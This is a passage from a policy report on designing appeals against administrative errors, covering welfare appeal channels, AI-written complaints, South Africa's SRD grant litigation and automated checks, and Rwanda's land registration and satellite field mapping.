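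| Paralegal | People near one | Everyone else | 20 minutes, plus about 3 hours of the paralegal's time |

For an agency with few staff, a phone line combined with a pay-day desk looks like the best start. Receiving the invented agency's 18,900 appeals by phone would take 3,150 hours, about a month for its 20 officers. The desk would reach people who will not call. Committees can reach more people, but some of GiveDirectly's recipients preferred phone data to village leaders for choosing who gets aid, because they thought leaders were more likely to be unfair. So people should always have a way to appeal without going through the committee.

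A complaint channel cannot solve a problem that the staff who run it have no power to fix. Ayliffe and colleagues conclude that complaint systems and similar tools suit some problems but not others, and cannot fully make up for a badly designed programme. In Indonesia the most common complaint was about who had been chosen, and district officials could do nothing about it because the national government set the quotas. Under pressure, they let villages ignore the quotas and divide the aid among more households. Before an agency sets up a phone line, it should work out which problems its staff can fix. They can correct late payments and wrong names case by case, but if thousands of people complain about a quota or a formula, the rule itself needs to change.

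### Helpers and brokers

Many people will need someone to read the notice with them and help them reply, as the charities near Chennai and in Hyderabad did. A trained paralegal can do this work. At three hours a case, one paralegal could help about 600 people a year, so 13 could help 7,800. If they found the right people, this would double the number of wrongly refused people who appeal to the invented agency.

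These examples can't show how much difference the help made, because charities may choose strong cases. An agency with too few paralegals for everyone could offer their help by lottery and compare how many people in each group got their support back. The agency could also see whether the help mainly raises the number of appeals or the share that succeed.

Where no free help is available, brokers can charge for helping. Sangri Devi's family already pays a kiosk for her yearly verification. Suppose a broker charges 2,000 rupees to restore a pension of 750 rupees a month after a year's gap. If the agency pays the arrears, the pensioner gains 7,000 rupees, so paying the broker makes sense. Banning brokers would leave her worse off unless someone else helped her for free. The more serious danger is a broker who works with an official to delay the cases of people who haven't paid, or who keeps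 the arrears.

An agency can make this harder by printing on every notice that replies are free and by sending arrears only to the recipient. It can also ask helpers for a name and phone number, then call some of their clients to ask what they paid. Agencies also need to watch for conflicts of interest. In Indonesia, the head teachers who handed out scholarship money also received parents' complaints about it.

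### When AI writes the appeal

A chatbot can now explain a letter, translate it and draft a reply within seconds. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* proposes such assistants to explain food-benefit decisions in terms of a person's own circumstances. This works only if the assistant has the facts of the case. If all it has is the words "rejected, ineligible", it can only guess at the reason, and a person who is given a confident but wrong guess could end up fetching the wrong certificate. For routine notices, an agency can avoid this risk by having a person translate a few dozen standard sentences once and record them for people who cannot read. Software then only needs to insert the names, numbers and dates.

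Easy drafting with AI has already increased the work of offices in richer countries. A senior caseworker in Britain's Labour Party said that AI-assisted emails had grown from a trickle in 2024 to an avalanche, and that AI had helped write half of the emails she received, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's report. Researchers use the term "agentic flooding" for large numbers of AI-made requests to public bodies. In Wales, the social services of Rhondda Cynon Taf council noticed more complaints that people had probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

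It is hard to separate AI's effect on the number of complaints from other causes. Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50 per cent above the same period of 2024, but Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, also lists a new law on renters' rights and greater awareness of those rights as causes. An increase may also include people who had good grounds all along but could not write a formal letter.

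For an agency with few staff, the effect of drafting tools depends on who uses them. Suppose the tools double the share of both wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal to the invented agency. It would receive 37,800 appeals instead of 18,900, and twice as many wrongly refused people would have a chance of getting the decision corrected. If the extra appeals came only from better-off people with smartphones who had been rightly refused, the agency would receive 30,000 appeals but no more from people it had wrongly refused. If long letters meant that each appeal took an hour, 37,800 appeals would occupy the 20 officers for more than a year.

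According to *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026), Ireland's data protection regulator has responded to AI-written complaints by asking people to "submit something short and to the point". A good notice makes short replies easy by asking a question that can be answered in one line. An officer can read "That is not our car" and look up the number in five minutes. At that speed, 37,800 replies would take about a month. Many cases will need longer, so the form should leave room for a document or a request to talk. The agency can also keep one open reply per case number, so that a program sending the same appeal fifty times creates only one case.

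Banning AI-written appeals would be a mistake, because officers can't reliably recognise them and the people who most need help with writing would lose it. A filing fee would also be a mistake, because it would deter a hungry family more than a company that files appeals for others.

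## Giving the reviewer the power to reach a different answer

A clear notice and an easy way to reply achieve little if the reviewer is not allowed to consider what the person sends. South Africans lodge about a million appeals a month against refusals of one grant. The rules bar them from adding evidence, and a tribunal rejects about 99 per cent of the appeals, according to lawyers who are challenging the system in court.

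### South Africa's relief grant

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as pandemic aid for unemployed adults. It pays R370 (about $23) a month to about 8 million people aged 18 to 59 whose monthly income is no more than R624. The official food poverty line is R855 a month, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). The institute, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court over the grant.

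The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications only online. Every month it compares each applicant with the population register and the records of the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the tax service. It also checks with the banks how much money reached the applicant's account, and refuses the grant if the total for the month is more than R624. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), says this bank check ignores the purpose of a deposit. If the bank check and the databases disagree, SASSA follows the bank check.

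The government made the system online-only in April 2022, when it also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued, and a settlement raised the threshold to R624. Polity (2026) describes the grant as the country's first fully digital large-scale social programme and reports that automated verdicts were often treated as final.

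Acts Online's *Regulations relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress* give an applicant 90 days to appeal online. She may not submit evidence or information that she did not give SASSA when she applied. An independent tribunal then has 90 days to reassess the decision against "the available information at its disposal".

Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 for their mother's medicine. The bank check counts the money as income, and SASSA refuses her for that month. She cannot attach the pharmacy receipt to her application because the online form does not accept extra documents, and she cannot send it with her appeal because appeals do not allow new evidence. The tribunal sees the same R700 and refuses her again. The Institute for Economic Justice (2024) complained that the appeal "simply entails repeating the flawed verification process" that causes most appeals.

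Reviewers once applied a different test on appeal from the one used in the first check. Under rules issued in August 2021, the income threshold counted only on appeal.

The tribunal's members are professionals from outside the agency, and parliamentary committees vetted new candidates in December 2025 (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). But independence does not help a reviewer who has only the agency's data. For grants other than the relief grant, the *Social Assistance Act, 2004* provides for a written appeal to the same kind of tribunal (Acts Online, 2004). The tribunal had received 2,591 appeals about SASSA's various grants by the end of September 2022 (People's Assembly). It received 3,595,147 about the relief grant for April to July of that year alone (SowetanLIVE, 2022).

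The government spent R27.3 million on deciding appeals across all grants in 2023/24, according to the Department of Social Development's *Annual Report 2023/24*. Spread over 10 million appeals, that is about R2.70 (17 US cents) each, which is too little to pay someone to read a case.

### The High Court judgment

Judge Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because officials do not update them regularly. People stay on the lists of the unemployment fund or the student aid scheme after they have left. The state argued that applicants should correct their own entries. The judge called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

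The state defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available. The judge disagreed, because some applicants share an account with relatives or hold money for other people. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the brother's R700 would not count. He accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the government was using these safeguards to cut the number of recipients and save money.

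The state's lawyers had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, and the judge said it should become "a complete rehearing of and fresh determination on the merits". The National Treasury, which joined the case to defend the budget, had justified the other rules by arguing that an appeal with new evidence would protect anyone whom the bank check wrongly excluded. Applicants did not have that kind of appeal.

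The order struck out the online-only rule for applications and the use of both the database and bank checks. It also deleted "not" from the rule that an appellant "may not" submit new evidence. But the judge kept the rule that appeals must go through the online platform, so someone who applied at an office because she had no phone would still need one to appeal.

The order can also be criticised for going further than it had to. Without the two checks, SASSA could still use an applicant's declaration and a questionnaire, but it would have no outside evidence of income. The applicants had proposed a narrower alternative for the bank check. Under it, SASSA would have had to report within six months on how it would fix particular faults, such as counting transfers within a household twice, and to ignore the bank results until the court was satisfied. A fresh decision needs information from both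 sides, and a bank record is useful evidence if the applicant can explain it.

### The hearing of August 2026

The government sought to appeal the whole judgment, including the part on evidence that its lawyers had conceded. The institute and #PayTheGrants asked the court to allow an appeal against only some of the orders. In March 2025 Twala refused to split the case and sent all of it to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

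That court heard it on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, counsel for the two organisations, said there were a million appeals a month and 99 per cent failed, which he called "a massive red flag". The government's figures are close to his. In 2024 the Department of Social Development said about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded, but it had approved only about 112,000 in the last financial year, which would be nearer 1 per cent. The department's director of appeals told The Citizen that most appellants now realise that appealing "may not yield positive results".

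Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, replied that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that staff could never reach that many. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, quotes him as saying that replacing it with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, but said SASSA tells them why, and they can then update the database and appeal.

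His remedy might help someone whom the unemployment fund still lists as employed, if the fund corrects its record in time. Waiting the full 90 days for the tribunal would cost her three months of grant, or R1,110. The remedy does nothing for the woman whose brother sent R700, because the bank's record of that deposit is correct.

The judges asked why people who cannot afford a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices. The state pointed to self-service kiosks, but Brickhill said SASSA had tried these at only some offices. The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, argued that anyone refused support by an automated decision is owed reasons specific to their case.

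The court had still not ruled as of 25 November 2026, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and put the grant's permanent replacement on hold until the judgment. Meanwhile, the Treasury has pressed SASSA to apply similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people, according to the Institute for Economic Justice.

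### What a 99 per cent refusal rate proves

A tribunal that refuses 99 per cent of appeals may be right nearly every time or unable to recognise a mistake, so the success rate of appeals does not measure the error rate. In South Africa the rules make the second explanation likely, because a check repeated on the same records gives the same answer unless a record has changed. The successful 1 per cent may therefore mainly reflect late updates to the records.

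In an October 2021 report, SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a Treasury team estimated that the system falsely rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. They inferred this from the age of the unemployment data, which officials had told them was one to two years old, because many people lose or change jobs in that time. The rules on income have changed since.

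The estimate can still be tested against the refusal rate. About 15 million people are in the system and SASSA pays about 8.5 million of them, which leaves 6.5 million refusals a month. Let *r* be the share of eligible people whom SASSA wrongly refuses. If everyone it pays is eligible, the number wrongly refused is

W = 8.5 million × r ÷ (1 − r)

If the people who appeal are typical of the 6.5 million refused, a tribunal that decided every case correctly would reverse W ÷ 6.5 million of the refusals it heard, where W is the number of people wrongly refused. If SASSA misses 35 per cent of eligible people, the tribunal would reverse 70 per cent. For 1 per cent to be the correct reversal rate, SASSA would have to miss fewer than one eligible person in 100, although both sides accept that its databases are unreliable.

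The people who appeal may not be typical, however. Appealing is easy for someone with a phone, so people with undeclared income may try every month, while hungry people without data give up. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely rightly refused people would have to be to appeal than wrongly refused people, if the tribunal was right in all of the 99 per cent of cases it refused.

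| Eligible people wrongly refused | Number of people | Share of all refusals that are wrong | How much likelier the rightly refused must be to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.6 million | 70% | 236 times |
| 10% | 940,000 | 15% | 17 times |
| 5% | 450,000 | 7% | 7 times |
| 1% | 86,000 | 1.3% | 1.3 times |

A 236-fold difference is not believable, and a 17-fold difference is hard to believe. Either the error rate is now far below the 2021 estimate, or the tribunal is upholding many wrong refusals. If SASSA pays some ineligible people, the numbers in the table are too high, but it would have to pay very many of them to change that conclusion.

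Part of the dispute is about what counts as income, not about the facts. The government maintains that every deposit counts. If so, refusing the woman who received R700 was correct and no receipt could help her, but under the High Court's definition it was a mistake. New evidence helps on appeal only if it is relevant under the rule, so a higher court that restored the right to send documents but kept the government's definition would mainly help people whose database entries are out of date.

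SASSA could use a small team to estimate how many of the people it refuses are eligible. It could draw 1,000 refused appeals and 1,000 unappealed refusals at random, then have officers visit each person and check their bank statements without knowing why the software refused the application. At four hours a visit, this would take about four officers one year. If 15 per cent of the appellants in the sample were eligible, the true share among all refused appellants would be between about 13 and 17 per cent.

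A second test would measure what new evidence adds. The tribunal could pick 6,000 appeals by lottery and give them to reviewers who may phone the appellant and accept documents. Because of the lottery, any difference in the success rate would come from the review, not from who appealed. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours.

### Staff for a million appeals a month

Van Eeden is right that people could not replace the software. Spending ten minutes on each of 15 million people would require 2.5 million hours a month, or about 15,600 full-time staff working 160 hours each. But spending ten minutes on each appeal would require only 167,000 hours a month, or about 1,040 full-time reviewers.

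If a reviewer costs R300,000 a year (an assumption), 1,040 would cost about R312 million. That is more than eleven times what the government spent on deciding appeals in 2023/24, but under 1 per cent of the R33.7 billion it spent on social relief that year. Paying the people whom the reviewers found eligible would cost far more, since another 4.5 million recipients at R370 a month would add R20 billion a year. The cost of these grants is therefore a stronger objection than the number of reviewers, but the High Court held that the state may not exclude eligible people to save money.

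Making each decision cover several months is an easy way to save reviewers' time. Appellants have to lodge a separate appeal for each month that SASSA refuses them, so one outdated entry can produce twelve appeals a year. If everyone appealed monthly for the same reason, a decision that lasted three months would cut the number of reviewers from 1,040 to about 350.

### Documents, sworn statements and sorting

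An agency can publish a short list of documents that reverse a refusal without further argument. A dismissal letter would cancel an old employment record, and a letter from a college would cancel an old student record. A person whom the population register lists as dead could appear at an office with her identity card. The clerk only has to decide whether the document is on the list and looks genuine, which might take three minutes. Some people will forge letters, so the clerk should phone a few of the employers and colleges named in them.

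Clear lists of accepted documents also protect applicants from a reviewer who trusts the software more than a letter. But the poorest people often have no such documents. A casual labourer whose employer sent him home without a word cannot produce a dismissal letter.

He could sign a sworn statement instead, and the agency could check some of the statements later. South Africa's regulations already allow SASSA to rely on a declaration from the applicant. If a reviewer earns R300,000 a year, a ten-minute review costs about R26, while a month's grant to someone who is not eligible costs R370. Accepting statements for one month without review therefore saves the agency money if fewer than 7 per cent of them are false (26 ÷ 370). If a statement lasts for three months, the limit is a little over 2 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm to an eligible person who waits for a review.

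People who have been refused for a good reason have a motive to lie, so an agency should expect more than 2 per cent and keep the period short. Spot checks are more likely to catch people the more often they repeat the lie. If officers check one statement in 20 each month, someone who signs a false one every month has a 46 per cent chance of being caught within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). The penalty should be repayment in instalments, because a threat of prison would frighten off honest people who are unsure whether a gift counts.

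Sorting appeals by the kind of error lets the agency use each method where it works. South African appellants already choose a reason from a list on the appeal form. Suppose that of a million appeals, 400,000 dispute a database entry, include a listed document and take three minutes each. Another 400,000 explain a bank deposit and take ten minutes each. The remaining 200,000 give no new fact, so the agency texts each appellant one question, and the quarter who reply get a ten-minute review. The reviews take 95,000 hours in total, which is the work of about 590 staff.

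Sorting can go wrong if the agency treats the reason an applicant selects as binding. A woman may choose "wrong bank information" because no option on the list describes her case. Reviewers should be able to move an appeal to a different queue, and someone who does not answer the text message should get a phone call before her appeal lapses. The agency can also use the queues to find rules that produce mistakes. If most appeals about employment concern records more than a year old, SASSA could stop using records of that age.

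### Neighbours as judges of need

Neighbours often know who has work, even when no document shows it. In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Vivi Alatas and colleagues tested how well neighbours judge poverty through an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages and neighbourhoods. The researchers randomly assigned each one a method for choosing who would receive a one-off payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3. Some used a proxy means test. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In the rest, residents ranked the households and a proxy means test was then applied to those ranked poorest.

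The researchers compared the choices with what households had reported spending in an earlier survey. The proxy means test misclassified about 30 per cent of households, while the residents' meetings and the combined method misclassified about 33 per cent. Even so, people were more satisfied with the outcome when residents chose. The researchers also found that residents used a different idea of poverty, which gave weight to a household's ability to earn as well as to what it spent.

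The experiment also tested whether powerful people would steer the money to their relatives. A second lottery decided whether only local leaders or the whole community came to the meeting, and the researchers found no sign that the leaders did so. But the payment was tiny, while South Africa's grant is worth R4,440 a year, which gives people a much stronger reason to lie for a friend. In Kenya's earlier health insurance subsidy, local politicians influenced the lists.

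Rankings also became less accurate as a meeting went on, probably because people got tired. That suggests asking neighbours about a few disputed cases rather than a whole village. A panel of neighbours could answer a narrow question, such as whether a man has worked in the past month, without hearing about his bank account. It would work less well in a city where neighbours don't know each other. Like a village committee, it should never be the only route.

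The table compares the designs for a million appeals a month. It assumes that officers check one in 20 sworn statements by phone, spending half an hour on each, and that a panel meeting covers 30 cases and takes an officer four hours, including travel.

| Design | Officer's time per appeal | Full-time staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same data again | Almost none | Almost none | Finds a mistake only if a record has changed |
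| Person reviews new evidence | 10 minutes | 1,040 | Reviewer may defer to the software |
| Listed document reverses the refusal | 3 minutes | 310 | Misses people without documents |
| Sworn statement with spot checks | 1.5 minutes | 160 | Expensive if many statements are false |
| Sorted queues | 5.7 minutes | 590 | Depends on people choosing the right reason |
| Panel of neighbours | 8 minutes | 830 | Favouritism and loss of privacy |

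Sorted queues look like the best basis for a large programme because they can include the other methods. Documents would settle simple cases, and sworn statements or panels would serve people without documents.

### When software decides the appeal

Automated appeals already exist, and South Africa's is the largest example here. People sit on the tribunal, but the department credits its "enhanced and comprehensive data validation process" with excluding many appellants. The phone line that turned down Florence Atieno in Kenya is automated too.

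Software repeats the first error when it has the same records and the same rule. A more capable model would do no better, and it might do harm by writing a fluent explanation for a refusal that rests on a false entry in those records.

Software can help a reviewer if it receives evidence that the first official did not have, such as testimony from the appeal hearing. Gizmodo reported that the US state of Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build a tool that reads the transcript of an unemployment appeal hearing and drafts a ruling for a human referee to review. However, a referee with a long queue may sign the draft without reading the transcript.

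For an agency with few staff, the safest arrangement lets software approve appeals but not refuse them. A program could read a photographed dismissal letter, match the name and date to the disputed record, and restore the grant at once. It could also transcribe a voice message in Zulu or put an appeal in the right queue. If it cannot approve the appeal, a person decides. Mistaken approvals would cost money, so staff should check a random sample of the software's approvals.

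The agency can test the reviewers in the same way. Each month it could add to their caseload 200 past refusals that it knows were wrong, with the evidence that proved it, and count how many they reverse. If they reverse only 20, they are following the software's first answer, even if the regulations allow them to overturn it.

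## Hearing objections before a land title is registered

To correct a title registered in the wrong name, a land registry usually has to take the plot from one family and give it to another, whereas a welfare agency can pay the arrears on a wrongly refused grant without taking money from another claimant. By the time the registry corrects the error, the registered family may have sold the land or borrowed against it, and the buyer or bank may have relied on the register in good faith.

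Jossam Potel, a director of the land rights organisation Landesa, gives an example from Rwanda in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2025). Two neighbours own one hectare each, but the register gives one 1.5 hectares and the other 0.5. The first borrows against the larger plot and fails to repay, so the bank auctions half a hectare that belongs to the neighbour. If the neighbour had objected before registration, an official could have corrected the boundary on the map. Rwandans who applied individually to correct a boundary used to pay at least 25,000 francs (about $17), according to The New Times' *Land disputes ease as govt fixes boundary errors*. Registering the plot had originally cost about $6.

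### How Rwanda registered 10 million plots

*Rwanda Land Tenure Regularisation Case Study* (Gillingham and Buckle, 2014) describes how Rwanda registered almost all its land for the first time between 2010 and 2013. The programme announced the work through meetings, radio, songs and plays, then hired villagers as para-surveyors. They learned to mark boundaries from other para-surveyors who had just finished a nearby area. The owner and, where possible, the neighbours showed a para-surveyor the edges of the plot, and the para-surveyor drew them on an aerial photograph, following visible features instead of measuring the ground.

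A local committee then checked the owner's identity card, heard witnesses and wrote down the claim, along with the names of the spouse and children. The owner received a receipt. In the trials before the national programme, all the adjoining neighbours also signed it, according to Ali, Deininger and Goldstein (2011) in *Environmental and Gender Impacts of Land Tenure Regularization in Africa*.

Anyone who disagreed could tell the committee. If the committee could not settle the matter, it recorded the dispute in a separate book and also gave the objector a receipt. The local office then displayed the map and the list of claims for 60 days. Next, the *abunzi*, local volunteers who settle disputes, mediated for 60 working days. A disputed plot could not get a title until someone had ruled on the dispute.

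Rwanda's programme covered 10.3 million plots at $5.47 to $6.48 each, compared with $10 in a similar programme in Kyrgyzstan and $69 in Lesotho. It employed 110,000 people, 99 per cent of them from the places where they worked. Only 0.1 per cent of plots ended up in a recorded dispute. That is about 10,000 plots, or five for each of the country's roughly 2,100 cells (groups of villages), few enough for volunteers to handle.

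Even a small fee kept people from collecting their land titles. Owners had to pay 1,000 francs (about $1.50), and by June 2012 they had collected only 42 per cent of titles. When the programme waived the fee for the poorest households, up to 99 per cent of them collected theirs. An agency that charged for objections would probably receive few from poor people.

### What the objection period missed

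The register contained many errors despite the low dispute rate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that officials have corrected 364,569 boundaries since 2020. That is about 35 times the number of plots in dispute at registration. Many owners discovered the mistake only when they tried to sell, divide or build on their land.

People can spot wrong names on a public display more easily than wrong boundaries. A woman can see, or hear from a neighbour, that her brother-in-law's name is next to her field, but she can't easily tell from a map on an office wall that a boundary is four metres off. The registry could give each owner a slip with the length of every side in paces ("42 paces along the road, 30 along the stream"), which anyone can check by walking.

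The display also could not help people whose claims the law did not recognise. Ali and colleagues compared rural households on either side of the trial areas' borders about two and a half years after the trials. Where land had been registered, legally married women were 17 percentage points more likely to have documented ownership, but women living with a man without a legal marriage were 8 points less likely to have it. About a quarter of couples had no marriage certificate, and some described as unmarried had held a customary or religious wedding.

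A woman in that position could object, but the committee had no duty to put her on the title. According to Gillingham and Buckle, some committees got around this for men with two wives by registering some of the husband's plots with the first wife and others in the second wife's name alone, if the husband agreed. Lawry, McLain and colleagues, in *Rwanda land tenure regularization program*, reviewed later research and found mixed outcomes for women and contradictory studies. A government that wants such women to keep their land has to change the rule before registration starts, because reviewers cannot apply a right that the law does not grant.

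### When sales go unregistered

A correct register goes out of date if people stop reporting changes. A 2015 survey by INES, a Rwandan higher education institute, found that 18.4 per cent of people who had bought, sold, inherited or given land since the first registration had not recorded the transfer. Half of those who gave a reason did not know that a system for recording transfers existed, and a third could not meet its requirements. Official transfer fees totalled 27,000 francs, whatever the land was worth.

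The law caused some of the problem because it bans dividing farmland into plots smaller than one hectare, while the average plot measured 0.13 hectares in the north and 0.37 in the east. A farmer who sells half of a plot that size therefore cannot register the sale. Officials told INES that people sold such land informally, or put both names on one title and later argued over who should keep the document.

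Ali, Deininger and Duponchel (2016), in *Using administrative data to assess the impact and sustainability*, found that registered sales in 2014/15 covered 5.6 per cent of housing land in the capital, Kigali, but only 0.1 per cent of farmland elsewhere. Farmland may change hands less often, but they also found that many rural transfers stayed informal.

Suppose 3 per cent of plots change hands each year. If owners fail to register 18.4 per cent of these changes, about 5 per cent of entries will name the wrong person after ten years. If they register none, the share will be 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Such errors can affect welfare decisions too, because agencies such as Haryana's check land registers to decide who is too wealthy to qualify for a pension.

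### When software draws the boundaries

Software can now outline fields on a satellite image before anyone visits. It relies mostly on visible differences between neighbouring plots, so it has trouble separating two families' adjacent plots of the same crop. *Delineate Anything v2* (2026) explains that one common type of model labels each pixel without treating fields as separate objects, so it merges adjacent plots that look alike.

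The best published accuracy for mapping small farms comes from Mozambique. Rufin, Hammer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *National-scale field delineation in Mozambique*, mapped the country's fields from images with 1.5-metre pixels. Their map separated active cropland from other land with 93 per cent accuracy. To measure how well the outlines fitted, they divided the area shared by the drawn and true fields by the total area the two cover together. The median score was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

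That is good enough for estimating harvests but not for registering a title. Half of the fields in the test scored below 0.81. At that score, a drawn plot of the right size has about a tenth of its area on somebody else's land. For an average plot in northern Rwanda, that is around 135 square metres, enough for a small house.

Coarser images make small plots almost impossible to outline. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) uses pixels that each cover 100 square metres, so the same northern plot fills 13 of them. Some plots in western Rwanda cover only 250 square metres, or two and a half pixels. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) compares its own software with three other tools in four regions. One of the three missed small private fields altogether, another found only some of them, and the third often merged neighbouring fields. The comparison favours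 the paper's own software, but these are the errors to expect with small plots.

If mapping software merges two neighbours' plots into one and both neighbours come to the hearing, they will see at once that the boundary between them is missing. But if only one comes, that person can sign for the whole field, and the absent family's land disappears from the map without any dispute. A registry that uses such software should therefore compare the number of plots on the map with the number of families that villagers say farm there.

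People may also accept a printed boundary line that is wrong because it can look official. To find out how often this happens, the registry could have para-surveyors map 300 plots on photographs without printed lines, then compare their boundaries with the software's. It could also move a few printed lines on purpose, count how many the owners notice, and then correct them. Software would save drawing time, but owners and neighbours would still have to walk the boundary.

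### Satellite images for and against forest dwellers

India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets people claim forest land that they occupied before 13 December 2005. The village assembly checks each claim, and committees of officials then decide. Claimants can use evidence such as elders' testimony and a site inspection. Because eligibility depends on occupation before a fixed date, old satellite images seem like an ideal way to test claims.

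Maps and images helped claimants in the Narmada district of Gujarat. Residents of more than 150 villages learned to use GPS with a local charity, ARCH-Vahini, and mapped the plots they were claiming. They then laid the maps over images from 2005 and 2009 to show that people had been farming there, according to Down To Earth's *Can technology support forest rights process*.

Elsewhere in Gujarat, officials overlaid the claims on the 2005 images without first measuring the plots. They rejected several because the plots in the images did not match those on the claim forms, according to Down To Earth's *Why the Dangs has not been able to implement FRA properly*. In July 2013 the Gujarat High Court ordered the state to reopen rejected claims and consider other evidence, including physical evidence on the land. The court said that demanding "strict proof" from forest dwellers would defeat the purpose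 of the law, Down To Earth's *Spirit of forest law being quashed in Gujarat* reports.

The order did not end the practice. In one village, officials had approved 4 of 78 claims. About 30 claimants were rejected again after the court-ordered review, although elders had testified for them and the village had inspected the land, according to Land Conflict Watch's *Villagers in Gujarat allege wrongful rejection of FRA claims*. In Khedasan, a district committee rejected every claim based on an imagery report from a research body that the state forest department had set up. Bharat Singh Limbad, a villager, learned this through an information request and told reporters that the committee should have sent a notice and held a hearing, according to Newslaundry's *Why Gujarat’s use of tech to verify forest rights claims is concerning* (2024).

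Between 2023 and 2026 Gujarat rejected 56,966 claims and granted 7,241, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Over 56,000 forest land claims rejected in Gujarat* (2026). These totals do not show how many rejections relied on images. Down To Earth reports that officials had earlier rejected about 29,000 claims for having fewer than two pieces of evidence, without using images. An image might have supplied the missing evidence for some of those claimants.

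An image that shows farming is much stronger evidence for a claim than an image that shows none is against it. Suppose a village assembly approves 100 claims, of which 80 are genuine. Because of trees, cloud and fallow seasons, the 2005 image shows farming on only 60 per cent of the genuine plots, and it wrongly seems to show farming on 5 per cent of the others. Farming is then visible on 49 plots, of which 48 have genuine claims. Of the 51 plots where no farming is visible, 32 have genuine claims. An official who rejects all 51 wrongs 32 families to stop 19 false claims. The sensible rule is to let an image support a claim, and to send someone to the site if the image shows no farming.

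In 2025 India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs asked students in a national competition to design an AI atlas of forest claims that would also find farms and ponds in satellite images. Such a tool could do for every district what the charity did in Narmada. It could also let officials reject claims faster than Gujarat's did, unless the rules stop them from refusing a claim because the tool found nothing.

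Better software would not remove the need for witnesses, because much of what a registry has to know is not visible from above.

| Question | What an image can show | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone farm here in 2005? | Often yes, if the sky was clear and a crop was growing | Elders and neighbours |
| Where does the plot end? | A hedge or path, if there is one | The neighbours on each side |
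| Who farms it? | Nothing | Neighbours, or receipts for seed or tax |
| Do they own, rent or borrow it? | Nothing | Both parties and their witnesses |
| Does someone else use it in another season? | At most some tracks or bare ground | Herders and the farmers who host them |

The same limits apply when a lender uses images to judge a farmer.

### Training people to settle land disputes

Rwanda's volunteer mediators told INES that they resolved 84 per cent of land disputes within a month, but people who had been in disputes said that only 43 per cent took less than a month. A third of these people still had an unresolved dispute. Gillingham and Buckle add that mediators can enforce the law only as far as they understand it, which matters most when custom and law disagree about a widow's or daughter's claim to land.

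In *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) tested whether teaching ordinary residents to negotiate and mediate helps settle disputes. They studied 246 towns in Liberia, where land disputes are common and courts are weak. A lottery chose 86 towns for the training, which reached about 15 per cent of adults there. A year later, the trained towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others. People who had not attended the training benefited too.

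The training also had side effects. Residents of the trained towns reported more punishment outside the courts, and there were signs of more non-violent disagreements. The disagreements may be a good sign if people who used to keep quiet now speak up, but punishment without a court is a serious harm. When the same researchers returned after three years, the fall in violence had lasted, but residents with political connections felt more secure on their land and those without them felt less secure.

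The trial tested mediation without land registration, so it cannot show whether trained mediators make the register more accurate. It suggests that an agency with few staff can get disputes settled without judges, and that it should monitor who wins. The agency could record each party's sex and whether they are related to a local leader, then have an outsider rehear a random sample of cases. If the losing party appeals to someone outside the village, the agency should not register the title until that appeal is over.

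### People who never see the display

About 19 per cent of the plots in Rwanda's programme did not qualify for a title at first. Roughly 6 per cent had an absent owner, often a refugee or someone living elsewhere in the country, and about 5 per cent had an owner with no identity card. The government provisionally registered unclaimed land as state property, and owners can still recover it by proving ownership. In November 2025 about 1.37 million plots, or 13 per cent, were still registered this way.

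The provisional status leaves families without a title for years, and they have to trust the state to give the land back. But it is better than registering the plot to whichever neighbour turned up, because it stops anyone from selling or mortgaging the land as their own. A registry could improve on it by recording who the neighbours say owns the plot, so that a returning migrant has some evidence to support a claim.

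Other people are nearby but still miss the display. *A quick, cost-effective approach to land tenure regularisation* (Ngoga, 2019) reports that in towns the teams had to mark boundaries at weekends, because owners were at work or had let the plot to tenants. People who cannot read will not learn much from a list on a wall. Officials could also read the names aloud at public meetings and on the radio, where 75 per cent and 59 per cent of people in the INES survey, respectively, had heard how registration works. A separate meeting for women, run by women, would let a wife learn that only her husband's name is on the claim without having to challenge him in public.

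Herders can lose a right that nobody disputes. If they bring cattle to a valley from January to March and claims are displayed from June to August, no one will mention them, and the new owner may put up a fence. The registry can ask every village which outsiders use its land and when, and keep the objection period open until after their next visit. Rwanda's claim books had space for people besides the owner who had an interest in a plot. A registry could use the same space to record a grazing season or a cattle track.

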